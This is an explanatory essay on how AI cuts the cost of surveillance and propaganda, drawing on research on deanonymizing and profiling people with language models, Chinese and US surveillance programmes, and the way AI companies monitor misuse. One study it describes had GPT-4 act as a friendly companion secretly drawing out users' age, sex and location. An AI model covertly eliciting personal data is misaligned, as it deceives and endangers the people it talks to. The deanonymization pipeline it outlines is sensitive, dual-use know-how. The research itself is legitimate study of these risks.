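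In the week that Storm-1516 released a story about Zelensky, roughly one in 20 searches about him or his wife mentioned it. Some of the people searching were presumably checking whether it was true. In 2023 they would have seen a list of links, perhaps including a fact-check. An AI summary that confirms the story could persuade even people who try to check it.

To reach new people, a chatbot would have to bring up a false claim when someone asked a more general question. Few people ask chatbots such questions during an election. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Users asked for advice on how to vote in only about one conversation in 10,000.

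The risk is greater on subjects that reliable sources have not covered, which researchers call *data voids*. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from GDI, which tracks disinformation, describes a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such subjects. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers, often without rebutting them. GDI chose the subjects because mainstream coverage was thin, so the models would presumably do much better on ordinary questions.

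Cheap writing helps a propagandist more in a data void than on social media, because a web page needs no followers. A program that searches for an obscure subject may find the page even if no person ever visits it. For a few dollars, a propagandist could have a model write hundreds of pages on a subject that no newspaper covers. But newspapers soon cover anything that many people ask about, so the voids that last are mostly on subjects that few people care about. A shocking claim can leave a void on a popular subject for the first day or so, before anyone has had time to check it. Brandt notes that Storm-1516 may have benefited from that delay without aiming at chatbots.

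## What it costs to watch people

Spying on people involves three kinds of work. *Collection* means obtaining a record, such as a tape of a phone call or a list of the places a car has been. *Interpretation* means working out what the record reveals. *Action* means using the result, for example to arrest or blackmail someone. Computers made much of the collection cheap years before ChatGPT, and language models are now doing the same for interpretation. Action still mostly requires people, as does checking that the earlier work identified the right person.

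### The Stasi's staff

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed many people to carry out surveillance. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the Stasi Records Archive. In a country of about 16.5 million, that was one employee for every 180 people, or one employee or collaborator for every 60. Some employees didn't spy on anyone, since the Stasi also provided bodyguards and passport inspectors. Still, a force of the same relative size in the United States would need nearly 1.9 million full-time staff.

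Much of the Stasi's work was reading, listening and writing. The Stasi Records Archive holds 111 kilometres of documents, including informers' reports and summaries of wiretapped conversations, and about 12 kilometres of file cards. A tape recorder could capture a phone call cheaply, but somebody then had to listen to it, summarise it and file the summary where another officer could find it. The Stasi could therefore understand only as many conversations as its staff had time to hear, however many phones it tapped.

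### The price of following a car

Collecting information about people became cheap first. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what American federal agents would spend to track a suspect for 28 days. An FBI agent cost about $50 an hour in pay and benefits. Following a car covertly takes about five cars, so that one can stay with the suspect whichever way he turns. With one agent per car and running costs of $5 an hour for each car, the total is $275 an hour.

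| Method | Agents on duty throughout | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | 5 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | 2 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | 0 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from a phone company | 0 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

The beeper, a transmitter that agents hid on the suspect's car, saved less than two-thirds of the cost, because two agents still had to follow the car. A GPS device reports its own position. Fitting and removing it takes four hours of agents' time, and the service costs $40 a month. Once the device is in place, another day of tracking costs almost nothing, so the police have little financial reason to stop when a suspect begins to look innocent.

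These estimates leave out the equipment and the time agents spend reviewing what they collect. For about $1.85 million, an agency could follow ten people by car for four weeks or 7,700 people by GPS, but it would then have to make sense of 7,700 people's journeys.

### Why difficulty protected privacy

Bankston and Soltani based their estimates on a real case in which police tracked a suspect named Jones for 28 days with a GPS device on his car. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, but they disagreed about why. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones* (2012), the majority objected to the police attaching a device to the car to obtain information. Justice Samuel Alito objected to the four weeks of monitoring, and Justice Sonia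 Sotomayor agreed with both objections.

Alito argued that the expense of surveillance used to protect privacy. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case.

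His argument amounts to the break-even condition, applied to the police instead of swindlers. Suppose, with an invented figure, that evidence against a minor drug dealer is worth $5,000 to a police force. The force would not spend $184,800 to get it, but would spend $240. The police want to catch the dealer just as much as before, but he has lost the protection that the high cost of surveillance, rather than any law, gave him.

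Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule for courts based on this argument. If a new technique costs a tenth as much as the one it replaces, or less, using it would violate a reasonable expectation of privacy. GPS tracking fails this test because it is nearly 300 times cheaper than following a beeper, which itself passes because it was only about 2.5 times cheaper than tailing someone with five cars. Bankston and Soltani admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Because the rule compares each technique only with the one before it, three successive fivefold falls in cost would make surveillance 125 times cheaper without breaking the rule. Their calculation also counts only the cost of collecting records, so it would miss a technique that made the same records much cheaper to interpret.

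### Recording what people do and understanding what they say

*The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (Schneier, 2023) uses the example of a private detective to explain the difference between collection and interpretation. A detective hired to put someone under *surveillance* reports where she went, whom she met and what she bought, while one hired to *spy* on her hides a microphone and reports what she said.

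The internet made it cheap to gather information about people, because phones, payment cards and apps routinely record their movements, purchases and contacts, and companies can afford to store the records. Cameras that read licence plates also record where cars go. The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* reports that the American company Flock Safety scans twenty billion vehicles a month.

Ordinary software can search such records without understanding language. One of Schneier's examples is a search for pairs of phones that move towards each other, switch off, and come back on an hour later while moving apart, which suggests a secret meeting.

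Conversations were much harder to search. Spyware could copy everything on a dissident's phone, but someone still had to go through it. Chinese censors could block posts containing particular words, but this was crude and easy to evade. A search for "bomb" finds film reviews and misses a plotter who calls it "the parcel". A language model can summarise an hour-long meeting, sort millions of conversations by topic, or pick out the person who keeps giving others instructions. Schneier expected this to lead to mass spying.

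He conceded that models miss things and make mistakes, but so do people, and a model can be copied a million times, unlike a good analyst. This was a prediction in 2023, not a measurement. He also noted that voice assistants were always listening but that nobody was yet saving the conversations. Collection was therefore still the obstacle to monitoring much of what people say aloud.

AI also makes it cheaper to interpret data collected years ago. An agency that stored a million people's messages in 2015 may have had no one to read them, but today it can give them to a model, a possibility the people who wrote them could not have taken into account.

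### Guessing personal facts from posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how much nine models could work out about people from their old posts. The models read 5,814 comments that 520 users of the discussion site Reddit had written between 2012 and 2016, and guessed facts such as each writer's age, income and location. In one of the paper's examples, a writer complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concluded that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

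GPT-4's first guess was correct about 85% of the time, ranging from 98% for sex to 63% for income. A guess counted as correct if it agreed with the researchers' own reading of the comments; they did not ask the writers. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal facts, and dropped the cases they were unsure of. The experiment therefore shows that a model could match a careful reader on fairly revealing material.

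GPT-4 was also far cheaper. It took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or 4 cents per writer. Two researchers spent about 112 hours on the comments, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour, or $4.30 per writer.

After a commercial tool deleted place names, ages and similar details, GPT-4 still guessed the location correctly about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

Staab and colleagues also tested a chatbot that tries to draw such facts out of people. They had GPT-4 play a friendly companion with the hidden goal of learning its user's age, sex and location. GPT-4 also played the users, with instructions not to reveal these facts, and the companion correctly guessed 59% of them. Real people might be more or less careful. A company that ran such a chatbot would not need to obtain anyone's posts, because its users would supply the information as they talked.

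### Putting a name to an account

Knowing that an anonymous critic is a middle-aged nurse in Leeds isn't enough to identify the person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could find an anonymous user's name. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each user to an AI agent that could search the web.

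The agent correctly named 226 of the users and named the wrong person for 25. It gave no name for nearly all the rest. It correctly identified 67% of all the users (its *recall*), and 90% of its answers were right (its *precision*). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while the same work could take a human investigator hours.

People who publish a link to their LinkedIn profile are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. The agent did less well on two small groups of Reddit users, identifying 52% of the academics and 25% of the people who had discussed their careers. It also seems to have identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interview transcripts that Anthropic had published, though the researchers had to judge those matches themselves.

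They then automated the search on a larger scale, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. This took four steps:

1. A model summarised what each account revealed about its owner.
2. Software found the 100 accounts whose summaries most resembled a given profile.
3. A model chose the best match from those 100, or none.
4. A stronger model checked the match and rated its confidence, so that the searcher could discard doubtful ones.

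With the threshold set so that 99% of answers were right, this method found 45% of the accounts. An older method, which compared lists of employers, cities, skills and so on, found 0.1%.

People are easier to identify when they write more. In another experiment, the researchers tried to match film fans' posts in one Reddit forum with the same people's posts in others. When 90% of their matches were correct, they identified 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

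AI seems to add less when the records are already in a neat table. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified people in anonymised film ratings released by Netflix by comparing them with public ratings on another site. Ko, Jeong and colleagues repeated this kind of matching in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), with very little information about each person. AI agents identified 79.2% of the people, while a conventional method identified 56.0%. The experiments differ in difficulty, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they fit Schneier's distinction, since a rating records something a person did, and software could compare ratings long before it could understand a post.

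### From a name to a life story

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a program the names and employers of 30 consenting computer scientists and had it search the web. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program gathered an average of 96 facts per person for less than $3, and 93% of them were correct. Human experts spent 18 minutes on each person and found 15 facts, all correct.

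In a second test, 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds checked their own profiles and confirmed 92% of the facts. One volunteer had posted about cafés near work and, at weekends, about another city. The program worked out their weekly commute, the location of their family home and their rough level of wealth, none of which appeared in any single post. Many of the people tested were academics, who leave more public traces than most people.

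A profile with 96 facts that is 93% correct contains about seven false ones, and a reader cannot tell which ones without checking. Such errors hardly matter to a scammer who wants a plausible opening line, but a false criminal conviction matters a great deal.

Lermen and colleagues point out that models mostly rely on clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise. But the price has fallen, so a jealous man who would never have paid a detective hundreds of dollars to unmask a stranger online might now pay $4. These experiments measured what the tools can do, not how many people use them this way.

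### Reading a million people's posts

Suppose a government wants to find people who are planning to sabotage power lines, and has 50 short posts from each of a million people. At about 50 tokens (word fragments) per post, that makes 2.5 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues give the price of Gemini 2.5 Pro as $0.626 per million tokens of input and $5 per million of output, so reading all the posts would cost $1,565. If the model also wrote 500 tokens about each person to weigh the evidence and reach a verdict, that would add $2,500. The total is about $4,100, or 0.4 cents per person.

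Analysts who spent five minutes on each person would need about 83,000 hours. At $20 an hour, they would cost $1.7 million, about 400 times as much as the model.

Carlini and colleagues' estimate is far higher, at least $20 per Enron mailbox, because the price depends heavily on how much each person has written and how good a model the task requires.

A saving of $1.7 million means little to a state. About 42 analysts could read the posts in a year, and the Stasi's full-time staff could have read them in under an hour. The saving matters more to a town council or a private company, which could afford $4,100 but would not hire 42 analysts.

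The difference in cost also matters to a state that wants to read messages continuously. Suppose the million people each write 50 new messages a day and the government can obtain them all. Keeping up would take more than 10,000 analysts working eight hours every day, which would cost about $600 million a year. The model would cost about $1.5 million a year.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Now suppose that 100 of the million people are saboteurs. The model flags all 100, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900, or about 10,000 people. The government then has a list of about 10,100 names, 99% of which belong to innocent people, because innocent people so greatly outnumber saboteurs in the population.

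Somebody then has to find the 100 on the list. The table shows the cost of three ways to check everyone, assuming an analyst costs $20 an hour and using Bankston and Soltani's figures for tracking.

| Check | Cost per person | Cost for 10,100 people |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst studies the person for an hour | $20 | $202,000 |
| GPS device on the person's car for 28 days | $240 | $2.4 million |
| Five cars follow the person for 28 days | $184,800 | $1.9 billion |

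Even an hour of an analyst's time per person costs about 50 times as much as having the model read the posts, so checking has become the bottleneck. The table also shows how one cheap technology can encourage the use of another. An agency that cannot afford to follow 10,100 people by car might instead put GPS devices on all of those people's cars, tracking 10,000 who have done nothing wrong.

The government could instead tell the model to flag people only when it is very confident. If *p* is the share of people who are real targets, *r* the share of targets the model finds and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, then

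precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

In the example, p is 0.0001, r is 1 and f is 0.01, so precision is about 1%. Reducing f raises precision, but a model that flags fewer people also misses more targets, which lowers r.

Lermen and colleagues used a fuller version of this formula to estimate how their method would perform if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find. If it reported only high-confidence matches, 90% of them would be correct, but it would find only about 9% of the matches that existed. A saboteur detector that performed equally well would name ten people, catching nine of 100 saboteurs and missing the other 91. A real detector would probably do worse, because two accounts either belong to the same person or don't, whereas a post about blowing up a substation may be a plan, a joke or a line from a film.

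A second model could check the first one's list. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, only about 100 innocent people would remain on the list. But the models would often make the same mistakes, such as flagging a joke, so many more would probably remain.

### Whom false alarms restrain

A careful investigator has to pay for these checks because, if he makes a mistake, a court may throw out his case or an innocent person may sue. The Flaw describes a case involving an error by Flock's system, in which a man named Upchurch reached a $35,000 settlement with the officer who arrested him. If 1% of the 10,000 innocent people on the list won that much, the government would owe $3.5 million for a search that cost $4,100.

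The threat of a lawsuit doesn't always make police check an alert before acting on it. In Arkansas, officers held a young couple with a baby at gunpoint after a licence-plate reader wrongly flagged their car as stolen, according to the Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026). Flock's plate readers send alerts to officers within seconds, which leaves them little time to question a match.

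A government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people can skip the checks. Prison cells and guards still cost money, but it could bar all 10,100 people from flying, or have their employers dismiss them, for little more than the cost of sending out the list. The Stasi often disrupted people's lives for what they might do, but its officers had to do this one person at a time.

Punishment would still work as a threat despite the false alarms. In the example, every saboteur can expect to be caught, while anyone else has a 1 in 100 chance of punishment. Avoiding sabotage therefore cuts a person's risk a hundredfold, which gives people a strong reason to obey. They also have a reason to avoid any joke, complaint or friendship that a model might misread. Schneier observes that people who know they are under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves. A government that wants silence may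 see this as a benefit.

Errors would restrain even this government if they were common enough. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of innocent people, the government would have to punish 300,000 of them, and obedience would offer much less protection.

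## Whether governments watch more people when it is cheaper

A government that could have a model read a million people's posts for $4,100 may not want to. On the amplification view, cheap surveillance matters only where rulers already wanted to control people, while on the cost view, a lower price also leads governments to watch people they hadn't thought worth the expense. The break-even condition allows for both, since a government may start buying surveillance when the price falls or when it becomes more afraid of its citizens.

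### What Chinese police buy after protests

The effect of fear is easiest to see in China, where local governments publish what they buy. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared those records with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. Among almost three million government contracts, they found 28,023 between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

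Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When a prefecture (an area below a province) had about 18 more incidents than usual in a quarter, it signed about 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher than usual before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it.

Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers used the weather as a check. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local weather, such as thunderstorms, affects whether a place has a protest, but it gives police no other obvious reason to order software. Police also bought more after unrest that the weather helped to explain, and the estimated effect was almost twice as large.

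These results show that political demand drives purchases. That fits the amplification view, since Chinese police wanted to prevent protests long before they had facial recognition. But the study could not test the effect of price, because it compared prefectures that faced much the same prices at any given time. In an invented example, preventing unrest is worth $5 million to a restless city and $1 million to a calm one. Only the restless city would buy a system that costs $3 million, but both would buy it if the price fell to $500,000. Contracts increased steadily across China from 2013, and falling prices may be one reason.

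Facial recognition also saved labour. A year after buying it, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of those they hired worked at desks instead of on patrol.

### Whether the systems prevent unrest

If facial recognition prevents protests, governments have more reason to buy it. Beraja and colleagues found that weather that usually increases unrest had less effect where police already owned more of the technology. They used weather because police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. A one-standard-deviation increase in what police owned reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by at least half where police had also bought many cameras.

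Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the real cause was a richer or better-run local government. But police still chose where to buy, and the estimate of a quarter is imprecise.

Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper on China, offers a possible reason. It argues that findings about surveillance and protest conflict partly because researchers have treated different technologies as one. A visible camera makes people careful about what they do in front of it, whereas software that identifies them lets police intervene.

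### Who imports surveillance

Surveillance AI has also spread to most of the world. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international sales between 2008 and 2021, mainly of facial recognition. Of the 100 countries with the largest economies, 92 had imported some. The table shows the average number of deals per country in that group.

| Seller | Deals per mature democracy | Deals per weak democracy or autocracy |
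|---|---|---|
| Any country | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Democracies imported more than twice as much, partly because they are richer. This suggests that rulers bent on repression are not the only ones who want these systems. Many uses are ordinary. One deal was for security on the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and some buyers were private companies.

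The timing of the purchases is better evidence of motive. In years with much more unrest than usual (one standard deviation more), weak democracies and autocracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China. They also bought more Chinese weapons in those years, but not more of other advanced technologies. Mature democracies did not show this pattern. The lower estimate is only just distinguishable from chance, but the finding matches the one from Chinese prefectures.

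China does not seem to have won these customers by being cheaper. The median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million, compared with $21.5 million for contracts from elsewhere. However, values were available for only about 5% of deals, and a Chinese contract might have included more cameras for the money.

They also found that of 21 weak democracies and autocracies that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought little. With so few countries, the difference could easily be chance. A ruler who is tightening control would also be likely to buy surveillance and resist democracy, so the purchases may not have caused the difference.

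### When somebody else pays

A better test of the cost view would give officials surveillance at little cost to them and see whether they behaved differently. China's Golden Shield Project came close to this. The central government paid for most of it, and counties received it at different times. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) used the difference in timing to estimate the project's effects.

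The project's first phase gave local police linked population databases and ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing to complain about local officials, the system alerted the police in his home area, who could send someone to stop him. The second phase added street cameras.

In Xu's theory, a dictator who doesn't know which citizens are determined opponents has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example with pensions and hospitals. If he can identify the opponents, it is cheaper to arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Cheaper surveillance should therefore lead to more arrests and less generous welfare, even if the dictator's aim of staying in power hasn't changed.

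The evidence fits this. About 40 prefectures completed the first phase of the system by 2005, and some 280 finished later. In counties that got the system early, spending on police, prosecutors and courts, not counting the system itself, grew 4% to 12% more than elsewhere, depending on the method. Spending on welfare and farming still rose in those counties, but by about 41 million yuan less per county than elsewhere, while security spending rose by 29 million yuan more. The shortfall in welfare and farming was larger than the extra security spending, so the counties were not just moving money to the police.

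For the second phase, Xu counted political prisoners. The 660 counties that received cameras early detained, on average, about 0.1 more people a year than other counties. That is roughly 60 extra prisoners a year across the 660 counties, but the average county detained only 0.13 a year, so the rate nearly doubled.

Counties that were already inclined to arrest people may have been quicker to install the systems. Xu tried to correct for this by comparing counties with similar past spending and arrests. The effects shrank but did not disappear. His list of prisoners came from human rights groups and was incomplete. The difference in arrests had vanished by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of known dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents had learned to hide.

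This study is some of the best evidence that the cost view applies to governments. County officials had always wanted to prevent protests, but when it became easier to find opponents, they arrested people they would otherwise have left alone or tried to placate. The study covers the years before language models, so it shows the effect of cheaper collection and matching of records, but not of cheaper reading.

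Surveillance can damage a government politically as well as cost it money. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (2020) reports Xu's survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged people from taking part in public life, but digital surveillance was less likely to damage their trust in one another or their view of the regime. In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu argued that digital surveillance could therefore expand quickly without much resistance. A government with a database can watch people without making them suspicious of their friends, as the Stasi did by relying on colleagues and neighbours to inform on them.

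### Plans for machines that read

Less is known about governments' use of language models to understand what people write. Some of the best-documented cases are only plans. Nimmo and colleagues describe a user, possibly in China, who asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe". The tool would supposedly scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for political, ethnic and religious content. The user said the client was a government, but OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used the tool, and promotional material is not evidence that it had a buyer.

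In June 2026 OpenAI reported that the people behind the "Tech and Tariffs" influence campaign had made a more ambitious request. They asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos, analyse what the videos meant and send out warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it.

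The proposed warning system for travel by Uyghurs, which another user described to ChatGPT in 2025, resembles the ticket alerts the Golden Shield provided years earlier. But automatically interpreting every video a person posts would be new, because no police force could have paid people to watch them all.

Other users asked ChatGPT to do the work itself. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked for the names of the people behind a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not identify the funders or organisers. Members of the June 2026 group also asked it to assess the risk to public order from protests, petitioners and crowds in Shanghai. Their vocabulary suggested links to China's public security system, though OpenAI could not identify their employer. These were actual uses rather than proposals, but they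 were small in scale, and a police force with its own open-weight model would not need to ask ChatGPT.

### "Catch and Revoke"

In March 2025 the US State Department launched "Catch and Revoke", a programme to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other groups that the government classes as terrorist. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that the programme included AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. The digital rights group EFF describes it as an apparent collaboration with the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, and says its full scope remains unclear.

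About 300 people had lost their visas under the programme by spring 2025, according to *‘Catch and Revoke’ Program Takes Off*, by the law firm Jackson Lewis. That figure doesn't show how many of them AI had identified, or how many other people it had flagged by mistake. A post that condemns a war is easy to confuse with one that supports a terrorist group, and the government could deport the programme's targets without first convicting them of a crime.

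The government wanted this information before it had AI models to process it. In 2018 the State Department proposed asking applicants for immigrant visas about their social media accounts. It was also willing to use human labour, and later in March 2025 it told consular officers to review the social media of everyone applying for a student visa. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported DOS plans to review more than 55 million visas for violations* lists both steps.

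Price could matter for the plan in that title. At the rates estimated earlier, reading 50 short posts by each of 55 million visa holders would cost the department about $92 million with analysts and about $220,000 with a model. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the visa holders, more than half a million people would come under suspicion.

Politics explains why the government went after students who criticised Israel, and a different administration with the same software might not have done so. But because reading posts is cheap, the government can check everyone instead of only people who have been reported. A student who posts only about football has lost the same protection as the people worth 10 cents each in the imaginary town.

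### When the supplier objects

Governments often buy AI from companies, which can try to limit how it is used. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

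Courts have disagreed about the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

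The two sides disagreed about who decides how the government may use Claude, not about its price, which the Pentagon could afford. The dispute shows that a supplier's terms are weak protection against a determined government, which can punish the supplier, go to another one, or use an open-weight model that no supplier controls. It does not show that the Pentagon was planning mass surveillance, because a buyer may refuse a restriction on principle.

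Evidence from the export trade supports the same conclusion. Of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data, three had adopted limits on such sales. IBM restricted them by type of regime, Microsoft would not sell to police departments, and Google would not sell to governments. Autocracies could still buy from China. The researchers found a similar pattern of Chinese sales before 2018, when the first of these limits began, so the limits do not explain why autocracies bought from Chinese suppliers.

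### Whether law can replace cost

A law that makes officials justify watching each person can restore some of the protection that high costs once gave. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone company. It had a court order, but not a warrant, which requires stronger evidence. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that obtaining at least seven days of such records was a search and generally needed a warrant.

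In his opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts treated the low price as part of the problem, writing that phone tracking is "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient compared to traditional investigative tools". Requiring a warrant raises the price. If preparing an application takes an agent five hours at $50 an hour, phone records that cost $30 then cost $280. The extra $250 hardly matters for one robbery suspect, but for a million people it would total $250 million, and it would not fall as computers improved. More importantly, judges would have to refuse nearly all the applications, because police would have no evidence against most of the million.

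This protection covers only what the court ruled on. The court did not question ordinary tools such as security cameras, and it did not decide whether a network of cameras that reads billions of number plates is an ordinary tool or a way of tracking people.

Governments can also buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and data brokers sell the records. In January 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy such data for intelligence purposes. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data to avoid the warrant requirement, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended.

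The agency's memo also contains some evidence against the cost view. The agency kept Americans' location data in a separate database, and its staff needed special permission to search it, which they had received only five times in two and a half years. One more search would have cost almost nothing, so an internal rule held them back. But the agency could change such a rule without asking a court or Congress, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether staff had followed it.

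In "Catch and Revoke" the government was reading public posts, so a warrant requirement would have done little to help the students. Their main legal protection was freedom of speech, which limits what officials may do with what they read. In August 2026 the federal judge Noël Wise ruled that the Trump administration's policies of deporting foreign students for their speech were unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). The ruling came nearly 18 months after the programme began, and until then a foreign student deciding whether to post about Gaza had to assume that software might scan the post and that she could lose her visa.

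## Ways to raise the cost of abuse

Having to apply for a warrant makes surveillance harder for officials. Warrant requirements don't restrain scammers or troll farms, so AI companies, platforms, banks and the police have to find other ways to make scams and propaganda harder to carry out.

### What each view recommends

On the amplification view, governments should focus on offenders and the institutions that catch them, because committed offenders would pay a small increase in costs. On the cost view, there may be too many offenders to arrest, so it makes more sense to raise their costs. In the imaginary town, raising the cost of an approach from 5 cents to 15 would protect the 90,000 people worth 10 cents each to the swindler, without any arrests. The 1,000 people worth $10 each would still need the police to catch him.

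Britain's banks fund a specialist police unit for payment fraud. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, the unit disrupted 157 serious and organised criminals in 2025 and prevented £273 million of theft, up from £64.9 million in 2024. Prevented thefts are hard to count, and this estimate comes from the funders' own trade association. The unit has secured 1,110 convictions since 2004, or about 50 a year, while British banks reported 248,070 cases in 2025 alone in which a criminal tricked a customer into transferring money. Convicting one gang leader may prevent thousands of cases, but beginners can see that their own chance of arrest is low.

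Both views support stopping money mules, because doing so removes some offenders and makes it harder for others to collect money.

### Refusals, monitoring and bans

AI companies can train their models to refuse harmful requests, although models differ widely in how readily they refuse to run a scam. Companies can also monitor what customers do and ban those who misuse the service. Musser extended his model of propaganda costs to estimate how much monitoring would deter. Let λ (lambda) be the chance that the company detects misuse from any one draft, *P* the cost of a ban to the propagandist and *p* the share of drafts he can use. Monitoring then adds, on average,

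extra cost per usable post = (P × λ) / p

Musser assumed that a ban would take up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, worth $6.84 at the midpoint. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, each checked post costs about 9 cents. Monitoring adds less than a cent to that if the company detects misuse in one draft in 1,000. At one in 100, it adds 9 cents and doubles the cost. At one in 25, it adds 36 cents, and it would be cheaper for the propagandist to have people write everything, at about 36 cents a post. Musser's own estimate of the detection rate needed to deter the propagandist completely is also about one in 25, with a 95% range from roughly one in 110 to one in eight.

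This assumes that human writers are the only alternative. If the propagandist can download an open-weight model that produces 90% as many usable drafts, his posts will cost about 10.5 cents each instead of 9.4, so monitoring can add only about a cent per post before he switches. Over ten million posts, that comes to at most about $105,000, compared with $2.7 million if he had to go back to human writers. Musser's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in all these figures, put the limit with such an open-weight model at under $250,000. If the open-weight model is just as good, monitoring can't add any cost. Open-weight models are probably nearly as good for short political posts by now, and the Chinese "cyber special operations" already relied mainly on them.

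Musser notes that monitoring still helps if propagandists are "sticky", meaning they keep using a familiar service even when another would be cheaper. There is some evidence that they do. Deepfakes remained a minor part of Russia's campaigns for years after the technology existed, although analysts in the 2010s had expected Russia to flood the West with them. AI-generated pictures became common in propaganda only when image generators became easy to use.

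Small operators also have less reason to switch to an open-weight model. Musser considered a propagandist who could spend $600 adapting one until it matched a commercial model. If the commercial service detected one draft in 1,000, the $600 would pay off only in a campaign of more than about 130,000 drafts. Monitoring is therefore more likely to hinder a beginner than a government ministry, so it is more useful if the cost view is right and beginners are the people to worry about. Hughes and colleagues found signs that commercial safeguards were limiting new harm.

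Monitoring also produces information about abuse. OpenAI learned of the Chinese operations through one man's use of ChatGPT. If he had used only an open-weight model, outsiders might not have known how large the operations were.

### Checks on accounts and advertisements

Identity rules help make it expensive to verify fake accounts in Japan, so other governments could also raise the price by law. But stricter checks also affect honest people who need anonymity, and they create a record that a government could use to identify its critics.

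Advertisements may be a better place to raise costs, since most businesses that advertise have no need to hide who they are. UK Finance reports that 66% of bank-transfer scams in 2025 began online, accounting for 32% of the money lost. Another 17% began with a phone call or text, accounting for 28%. These figures rely on information from victims, who may not know where a scam started. UK Finance attributes the rise in investment scams to fraudulent advertisements and social media posts, and the "Date Bait" gang also depended on advertising to find victims.

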